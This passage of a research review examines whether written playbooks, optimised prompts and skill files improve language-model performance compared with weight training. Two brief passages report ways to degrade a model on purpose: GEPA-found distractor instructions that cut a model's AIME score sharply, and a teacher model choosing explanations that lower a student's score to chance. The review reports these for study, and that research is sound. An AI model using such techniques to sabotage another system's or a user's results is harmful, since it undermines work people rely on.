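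Storing lessons and testing texts worked best together. On three of the games, the average win rate rose from 23.8% to 27.1% when the program only tested candidate texts, and to 34.2% when it only stored lessons. It reached 48.1% when the program did both.

Some texts also helped in games they weren't written for. The text from Simple Tak raised the win rate in Kuhn Poker by 26 points, while the text from Kuhn Poker raised it by 18. Each figure is based on about 50 games, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Xie and colleagues think general habits carry over, such as taking turns properly, writing moves in the right format and planning a few steps ahead. Only one of the four texts written for other games helped in Briscola.

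### A stronger writer and a weaker player in 2048

In the puzzle game 2048, the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid and merges equal ones, while new tiles appear at random. Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Conquer*, first had two language models play it on their own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly reached the 512 tile, but each game took more than an hour. GPT-4o was much faster but never got past 256. The researchers therefore had Claude write the strategy and GPT-4o play.

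GPT-4o played 25 rounds of 20 games each. After each round, Claude read the game records and GPT-4o's reasoning, then rewrote the strategy. The average score rose by 12.3 points per round, or about 300 points over the whole experiment, which is well within random variation. Of the 500 games, 99.2% ended below 5,000 points, and none reached the 1,024 tile.

Claude had more success when it wrote code. In a second experiment, it wrote a function that scored boards, and a search program used the function to choose moves. The average score rose by 473 points per round over 30 rounds of ten games, and 5.3% of the games reached the 2,048 tile. Later versions of the function gave higher scores to boards with the highest tile near a corner and the others in descending order along a winding path.

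Bai and colleagues conclude that a written strategy can't cope with the randomness of 2048. But the scoring function also stayed the same during a game and faced the same random tiles. A more likely explanation is that GPT-4o couldn't apply the advice accurately over hundreds of moves. Following advice such as "Keep the highest tile in a corner" requires working out what each slide will do to the board, which the search program did for the scoring function. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how well GPT-4o and the search program can apply a strategy than of whether strategies should be written in prose or code.

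### A playbook combined with training

Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, report much better results for a small model, Qwen3-4B, that writes a rulebook and a playbook while it learns. It needs the rulebook because nobody tells it how the game works. In Minesweeper, where the player must uncover every safe square without hitting a mine, the playbook includes the rule that if a number has exactly as many hidden neighbours as mines left to account for, all those neighbours are mines. It also includes advice against starting at the edges, where squares have fewer neighbours and reveal less.

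The model succeeded in 54% of its Minesweeper attempts, compared with 26% for an untrained copy that received the true rules. In Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, the rates were 97% and 79%. The model also learned to solve 84% of its Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each rate comes from 256 attempts.

These gains can't be credited to the playbook, because Wang and colleagues also trained the model's weights on its results. The model hardly improved without the rulebook, but they didn't report a test that removed only the playbook. They also froze the weights of a model trained on Frozen Lake and let it write new texts for Minesweeper, where it reached 47%. The new texts may explain that score, but the earlier training could also have made the model better at reasoning about grids. Measuring the playbook's effect would require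 the same trained model's score without it.

### Advice that states when it applies

Sabotaging a mission can be a good move if only one spy does it but disastrous if two do. Advice that leaves out such conditions relies on the reader to notice them. *TactiNavi* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach for human players of a commercial video game. The coach stores each strategy's conditions separately. If a strategy needs a support character, for example, the coach checks whether the player owns one before recommending the strategy. If the player doesn't, the coach suggests something else and explains why. If the coach lacks that information, it looks for it or asks the player.

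The researchers compared three ways of giving the coach its knowledge, using 197 real requests for strategic advice. For 36 requests whose strategy had a requirement, they also changed the player's data so that the requirement was no longer met or the information was missing.

| Form of knowledge | Length in tokens | Correct replies | Strategy misapplied after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate facts | 767 | 57.9% | 10.4% |
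| Prose guide | 1,298 | 82.5% | 18.1% |
| Strategies with conditions | 1,477 | 82.0% | 10.4% |

The conditions made the text 14% longer and no more accurate in the original situations. They helped only when the situation changed. The separate facts led to few misapplied strategies because they contain very little strategy.

The difference between 18.1% and 10.4% is not quite statistically significant (p = .062). The comparison also favours the conditions, because the program rechecked them after each change, while the prose guide kept the text written for the original player. The study measured whether the coach's replies were correct, judged largely by the same model that wrote them. It didn't measure whether the players won more battles.

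As a control in the same study, Liu and colleagues reran the unchanged system on requests it had got wrong, and it got 38.4% of them right, because a language model's answers vary. Someone who edits a playbook after a failure and retests only the failed cases will therefore see a large improvement even if the edit does nothing. Of 15 groups of changes that the team had already released, only one passed a stricter test on new requests.

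### Strong teachers and weak readers

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, tested how much a weaker model gains from a stronger one's advice. Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, described the rules and strategy of six games in writing, including checkers, poker and noughts and crosses. Versions of the same model with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights then played 20 matches of each game against Qwen2.5-32B, with and without the text.

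The smallest model won less often with the text than without it in all six games, while the two largest won more often with it in most of them. Twenty matches are too few to measure the effect in any one game. But if the text had made no difference, the smallest model would have had only about a 1 in 64 chance of doing worse in all six.

The paper's experiment with an instructor is less relevant than its name suggests, because it concerns mathematics and the learner's weights change as it trains on the instructor's solutions. Learners improved more when they could ask one question about each solution, and the larger ones benefited most. On one set of arithmetic problems, the 32-billion-parameter learner improved by 25.7% with questions and 18.2% without. A playbook can't answer questions, so its writer has to guess what the reader won't understand.

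A strong model that already plays well can gain less from advice than a weak one. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini's finished texts for three games to two other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had won about 32% of its games, improved in all three. Grok 4 Fast, which had won about 44%, gained 23 points in its weakest game but lost 8 and 6 points in the two it already played well. Like the people in the Island Game, a model seems to need both enough ability to use the advice and enough room to improve.

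An older study shows that a teacher may do better by explaining less. In Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, one language model could explain only a limited share of a test's questions to a weaker one. The questions had yes-or-no answers and required several facts. The student got 58% right on its own and 63% with an explanation for every question. To choose which questions to explain, the teacher estimated the value of each explanation as

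*U* = *c*(with explanation) − *c*(without),

where *c* is the student's predicted confidence in the right answer. When the teacher explained only the 40% of questions with the highest *U*, the student's score rose to 71%. Explaining the rest lowered it again, because the teacher's explanations were sometimes wrong or unhelpful.

The teacher needed the correct answers to make this choice. When it had to rely on its own answers, explaining the best 20% of questions raised the student's score by at most two percentage points. The teacher could also use the same method to lower the student's score to the level of guessing, by explaining the questions with the lowest *U* first.

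### New knowledge, reminders and longer prompts

A playbook might help because it contains information the model lacks, because it prompts the model to use information it already has, or just because a longer prompt changes the model's behavior. Few studies have the controls to tell these explanations apart.

A longer prompt doesn't explain the playbook's gain in Werewolves. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write 1,617 words about everyday social life, with no mention of games. This text raised the werewolves' win rate only from 37% to 42%, while the shorter playbook raised it to 67%.

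Reminders clearly help in some cases, as in MEMO's comparison with a plain instruction to reason. Qwen2.5-32B also played better in most games after reading a text it had written from what it already knew. But the generic advice in the SPARTAN experiment, which was also a reminder, had no clear benefit.

New knowledge is easiest to recognise when the text contains a fact the model could only have discovered by playing, such as how the other side values its resources in Simple Negotiation. The best SPARTAN playbook is harder to classify. GPT-5-mini could surely have written most of its advice without playing, but it may have learned from the ten games which of many familiar ideas work. The rules-only playbook, which the model wrote without that evidence, recommended probe votes.

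The records alone were not enough to help GPT-5-mini, whose average rating changed by −1 point when it received the rules and two complete records of games its side had won. Saha and colleagues found something similar with ten worked questions in the student's prompt. The student scored 59% on new questions when the examples gave only the answers and 61.6% when the stronger model had explained them. When the student had written the explanations itself, it did worse as more examples were added, so the benefit depended on who wrote the explanations.

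Swapping the winners and losers in the ten records before the model writes its playbook would test whether SPARTAN learns from its results. If the playbook still helped just as much, the model would have learned nothing from the results, and the benefit would have to come from the reminder or from seeing how the game is played. He et al. did not include this control.

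## Optimised prompts compared with training the weights

MEMO improved its game advice by testing many candidate texts and keeping the best. Prompt optimisers apply the same idea to any task that a program can score. They search for the instructions with which a language model scores highest, while keeping the model's weights fixed. An optimiser can run the model to measure how it responds to a text, whereas the teacher in theoretical models of teaching has to predict the learner's response.

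The main alternative to optimising a prompt is to train the model's weights on the task. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much of the improvement from training could also come from a page or two of text.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser that learns from written diagnoses of its own failures. They presented it at ICLR in 2026. The system it improves may use several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and another for summarising the results. GEPA starts with a minimal version of each and repeats these steps:

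1. It picks one of the candidates found so far and has it attempt three training tasks.
2. It collects the record of each rollout, the score, and any comments the scoring program can supply, such as an error message or a list of documents the system failed to find.
3. A language model reads all this, works out what went wrong and rewrites one of the prompts.
4. The new version attempts the same three tasks. If it scores higher than before, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

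When the allotted rollouts run out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

In the first step, GEPA chooses only among candidates that score best on at least one validation task, and favours those that lead on many. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore remain a candidate if it alone solves a certain kind of question. Across four tasks, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points. Always rewriting the best candidate so far produced a gain of 6.1 points, and tended to stop improving after one good idea.

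GEPA can also merge two candidates that have the same ancestor but improvements in different prompts, by taking the improved version of each prompt. Merging raised one model's average score by about a point and lowered another's by 2.5.

Questions in HotpotQA, one of the tasks, require information from more than one Wikipedia article. The system searches once, summarises what it finds and searches again. The starting prompt for the second search only told the model to write a query from the question and the summary. GEPA's version explains that the first search usually covers one part of the question, so the second should look for what is missing instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region. The abridged prompt in the paper has about 440 words, or roughly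 2,400 bits at one bit per character.

### Results against GRPO and MIPROv2

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. In this comparison, GRPO had the model attempt each problem 12 times, then made the attempts with above-average scores more likely. They also tested MIPROv2, an optimiser that searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, GEPA used 3,936 on average, and MIPROv2 had about the same budget as GEPA. The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

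| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
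| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |
| Gap closed, if 100 is the ceiling | – | 7% | 5% | 18% |

With GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model whose weights the researchers couldn't train, MIPROv2 raised the average score from 53.0 to 58.7, and GEPA raised it to 65.2. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0, whereas trained weights can't be moved to a different model in this way.

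GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, whose worked examples take up a lot of space. (The paper is inconsistent about the typical difference: it describes GEPA's prompts as a third shorter in one place and as less than a third of the length in another.)

### What a written diagnosis adds

A win-or-lose result carries at most one bit. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give the limit for *k* attempts at a task as

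*k* × *H*(*R*) bits,

where *H*(*R*) is the uncertainty about the result before each attempt. A model that succeeds half the time gets a full bit from each attempt, but one that succeeds once in 100 attempts gets only 0.08 bits on average. A written comment can carry much more. Naming one missing article in a collection of five million takes 22 bits.

Most of those 22 bits are useless for the next question, which needs different articles. The useful part is the pattern behind the failures, such as searching again for the parish when the question was about the region. A language model can identify this pattern from a few records because it has already learned a lot about searching. It can also identify which step failed, whereas a bad query and a bad summary can lead to the same final score. GEPA matched GRPO's best validation scores on four of the tasks after only 102, 32, 6 and 179 training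 rollouts, not counting the larger number it used for validation.

It is less clear whether the prompts improve because the rewriting model reads the failures. In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) varied what that model reads. They used a search similar to GEPA's on five sets of questions, with Qwen3.5-9B both solving the tasks and rewriting the prompts. In most versions, each new prompt had to beat the old one on three training questions before it was tested on the larger validation set. The table's last column leaves out LiveBench-Math, where the gains were exceptionally large.

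| What the rewriting model saw | Average gain | Without LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| Failures and successes in similar numbers | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| A random mix | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| No examples in every other round | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| No examples | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| No examples, and no test on three questions | 1.4 | 0.0 |

Reading failures raised the LiveBench-Math score from 34.0% to 67.7%. Some of this gain may come from more answers finishing within the length limit, because those cut off counted as wrong. On the other four sets, prompts written without seeing any examples did at least as well, provided the program tested them. The optimiser may therefore succeed largely by trying many sensible instructions and keeping those that work.

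Zhou and Cheng ran only one search for each combination, so the exact order could easily change if the searches were repeated. None of the nine strategies they tried helped on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The only strategy that scored higher than the starting prompt had left that prompt unchanged. An instruction can't supply much of the physics or chemistry a model lacks.

A stronger model may write better diagnoses. *P^2O* (2026), which combines prompt optimisation with training the weights, compared a small model that rewrote its own prompts with one whose prompts came from a stronger teacher. The teacher's best prompt scored 31.7% on a set of hard problems, against 26.7% for the model's own. The search had used these same problems to select the prompts, so the scores may be inflated.

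### Where the comparison flatters prompts

GEPA's average lead over GRPO comes mostly from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, the lead averages only 0.7 points. HotpotQA and HoVer both require the system to find documents, and GEPA's feedback listed the ones it had missed, while GRPO received only the score. This is a real advantage of learning from text, but it depends on a scoring program that can identify the right documents.

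GRPO also had a fairly short training run. Agrawal and colleagues mention that recent projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. On HotpotQA, GRPO gained one point, while the optimised prompts gained 20 with the same model and no change to its weights, so the training run had clearly not come close to the model's limit. The run lasted 500 steps, and corrections accumulated over 20 steps before each update. If these are the same kind of step, the weights changed only 25 times.

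The main experiments used LoRA, which saves computing power by training only a small set of added weights. Agrawal and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer, so LoRA is probably not the main cause of the gap. GRPO did better only on AIME, which has just 30 test problems, so its six-point lead there could be chance.

The starting prompts were also very bare. They didn't include an instruction that a second search should look for something new, which a person could have written in a minute. GEPA discovered this automatically, but part of its gain comes from correcting an uninformative prompt.

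Later work supports this last concern. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran the official version of GEPA on two newer models that reason before answering. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, it raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 82.8% to 90.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 85.2% to 90.8%. DeepSeek improved mainly by giving complete answers in the expected form. On HotpotQA, GEPA helped neither model, and for Qwen it returned the starting prompt unchanged. In a pilot that started from a carefully handwritten prompt, GEPA did not find a better one.

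In the later HotpotQA experiment, though, the models received ten paragraphs that already contained the answer. They had no search queries to write, so GEPA's best lesson from the original experiment would have been useless. Zhou and Cheng also supplied the paragraphs, and their nine strategies gained only 1.4 points on average.

Giummarra and colleagues explain why a gain during the search may not last. If an optimiser tests *k* equally good prompts on *n* questions and keeps the best, luck alone produces an apparent gain of about

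(σ / √*n*) × √(2 ln *k*),

where σ measures how much the difference between two prompts varies from question to question. They calculated this for SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a page of instructions and keeps an edit only if the score on a selection set rises. On MATH-500 with DeepSeek, it tried 20 versions on 50 questions, with σ = 0.24, so luck could account for about 8.3 points. SkillOpt reported a gain of 6 points, which shrank to 0.4 on new questions. The formula treats the versions as independent, so it is only a rough guide.

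### Thirteen numbers that unlock a skill

A short prompt can improve a score a lot if the model already has the skill and only needs to use it. Morris and colleagues measured how small a change to the weights can do the same. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a set of 13 adjustable numbers, which fixed random matrices turn into changes throughout the network. They then trained only these numbers, using reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems.

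Training just 13 numbers raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, closing 63% of the gap to a perfect score. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is as much information as about 38 words of ordinary English. On six mathematics tests, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

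Thirteen numbers hold too few bits to teach a model arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already knew the mathematics and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. Their results support this. In the comparison of six tests, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K instead of 76%, and the 13 numbers add only 3.6 points. If a different test procedure can raise the untrained score by 12 points, much of the larger gain from the 76% baseline may come from answering in the expected way.

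The model's earlier training matters too. Llama models needed about ten times as many adjustable numbers as Qwen models to do equally well, and Qwen may have seen similar problems before. Larger models needed fewer. When Morris and colleagues trained Qwen to copy worked solutions instead of rewarding it for correct answers, it reached only 83% with 13 numbers. They think copying uses the limited space for irrelevant details of the solutions, while training with rewards favours what leads to a right answer.

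No one could have written the 26 bytes directly. Finding them took about 90,000 rollouts (7,500 problems, with four attempts at each in each of three passes), and they work only in this model with these particular random matrices. Still, they show that a large improvement in a score can require very little information.

A score can also drop sharply without any loss of skill. Agrawal and colleagues had GEPA search for instructions that lowered the score but still described the task correctly. It added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a normal prompt, and GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. The model usually ended its response by copying the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in.

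### A page of advice and a corpus of explanations

Some skills can't be unlocked because the model doesn't have them. Qwen3-4B, a small model, solves almost no chess puzzles. Reinforcement learning can't improve it much either, because a model that never finds the right move never receives a reward. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore trained it on written explanations first.

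The researchers balanced the puzzles so that rare themes had enough examples. For each puzzle, Stockfish calculated the best line of play, and a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, explained the solution in four to ten sentences. The model was told to write as if it were discovering the move, so that the explanation would show how to find a move instead of justifying one already known. With 8,000 examples, these explanations led to a score of 20.1%, compared with 16.3% for explanations not written this way.

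After training on about 39,000 explanations, the small model found the right first move in 40.9% of 900 test puzzles. Reinforcement learning, which now had some correct answers to reinforce, raised this to 48.1%. Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the explanations, scored 40.8% on its own. The small model could surpass it because the moves in those explanations came from Stockfish.

If the explanations were about as long as the trained model's own answers, they total about seven million tokens, or about 10,000 pages. The score rose with the number of explanations, from about 20% after 8,000 to 29.7% after 16,000 and 40.9% after 39,000, with no sign of levelling off. It also rose with the number of adjustable weights, from 32.1% with a small LoRA to 38.8% with a larger one and 40.9% when all the weights were trained. For the mathematics problems, by contrast, training only 13 numbers produced most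 of the possible gain.

We would expect this if chess skill consists largely of learned patterns, which are too numerous to fit on a page. The experiment doesn't show how much a page of advice would have helped, because Tang and colleagues didn't put one in the small model's prompt. Their main comparisons also don't include a model trained on the moves alone, so the explanations may have contributed less than Stockfish's 39,000 correct answers.

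### Rules that describe part of a strategy

Text can also guide training without containing the whole strategy. In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2024), a program practises a task, then a language model compares the program's best and worst attempts and writes a rule that explains the difference. The program practises again with the rule as a guide, and the cycle repeats.

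In one task, the program learns to find its way through a maze of 49 cells. It learns a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each move *a* in each cell *s*, and uses the move that maximises

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *λ* log π_rule(*a* | *s*)

when it updates these values. Here π_rule is the probability that a language model, after reading the rule, would choose the move, and *λ* sets how much the rule counts. Where the rule gives no guidance, all moves get the same bonus and the program relies on its own experience.

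Some cells in the maze are coloured. The best move from a red cell is south, and from a blue cell north and then east. All the final rules included the advice about red, and 60% included the advice about blue. In the original maze, the rules didn't help the program learn faster. In a new maze with the same colour code, programs with a rule learned faster than programs without one.

Llama 2, a language model from 2023, never reached the goal within the time limit when it navigated the maze using only the final rules. The rules cover the coloured cells but not the route through the others. A newer model might explore the maze more sensibly, but it would still have to find that part of the route itself.

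Srivastava and colleagues included a control much like the one missing from the SPARTAN study, in which they shuffled the scores of the attempts before the language model wrote its rule. Programs guided by the resulting rules learned more slowly than programs with no rule, so the benefit of a real rule depends on its content.

The rules also helped people. Fifty students had to solve a new maze in as few steps as possible. One group received a rule, another received a map with the best move for every cell of a similar maze, and a third received nothing. Those with the rule needed the fewest steps. At two bits per cell, the map contains 98 bits of instructions, but most of them apply only to the old maze. The short rule was more useful because it contained only advice that applies to both mazes.

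Another task was to lift a heavy paper bag with a robot arm. A vision-language model recommended gripping the handles, which is sensible for a light bag but can tear a heavy one. After comparing successful and failed attempts, the model wrote a rule to grasp the bag by its left side, and the robot learned faster with this rule. The robot learned exactly where to grip through practice, and a separate controller moved the arm.

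### Skill files for working agents

Language models that carry out office or programming tasks now often use skill files, which are short written procedures that a model can open when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these files help. Each of its 87 tasks came with one or more skills that people had written for that kind of task, and the skills did not contain the task's answer. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, the average success rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, which closed about a quarter of the gap to 100%.

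Tasks with compact or standard-length skill documentation gained more (19.0 and 21.5 points) than tasks with detailed (14.5) or comprehensive documentation (0.7). Tasks with four or more skills gained less than tasks with one to three. Li and colleagues didn't test long and short versions of the same skill on the same task, so the tasks with long documentation may have been harder to help with. Among publicly available skills, the median length of the main file is about 1,200 tokens, or a page and a half.

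The gains were largest where models are likely to lack a specialised procedure, at 28.8 points in natural science compared with 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. This suggests that a page can add knowledge as well as help a model use what it already knows, if what the model lacks is a format, a setting or an order of steps. But several of the most helpful skills also included scripts, which the model can run without understanding them, so their help didn't come from the text alone.

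Models couldn't easily write such files for themselves. When three of the systems used skills they had written themselves, their success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Some of the files contained mistakes stated confidently, the systems never opened others, and writing the files took effort away from the task. Even the human-written skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed a heavy procedure without explaining when a simpler one would do.

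The average gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they did not include a control with irrelevant text of the same length. The agents also always had the right skills available. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a test in which agents must choose from a library of skills and may carry memories of earlier work, but it does not yet report results.
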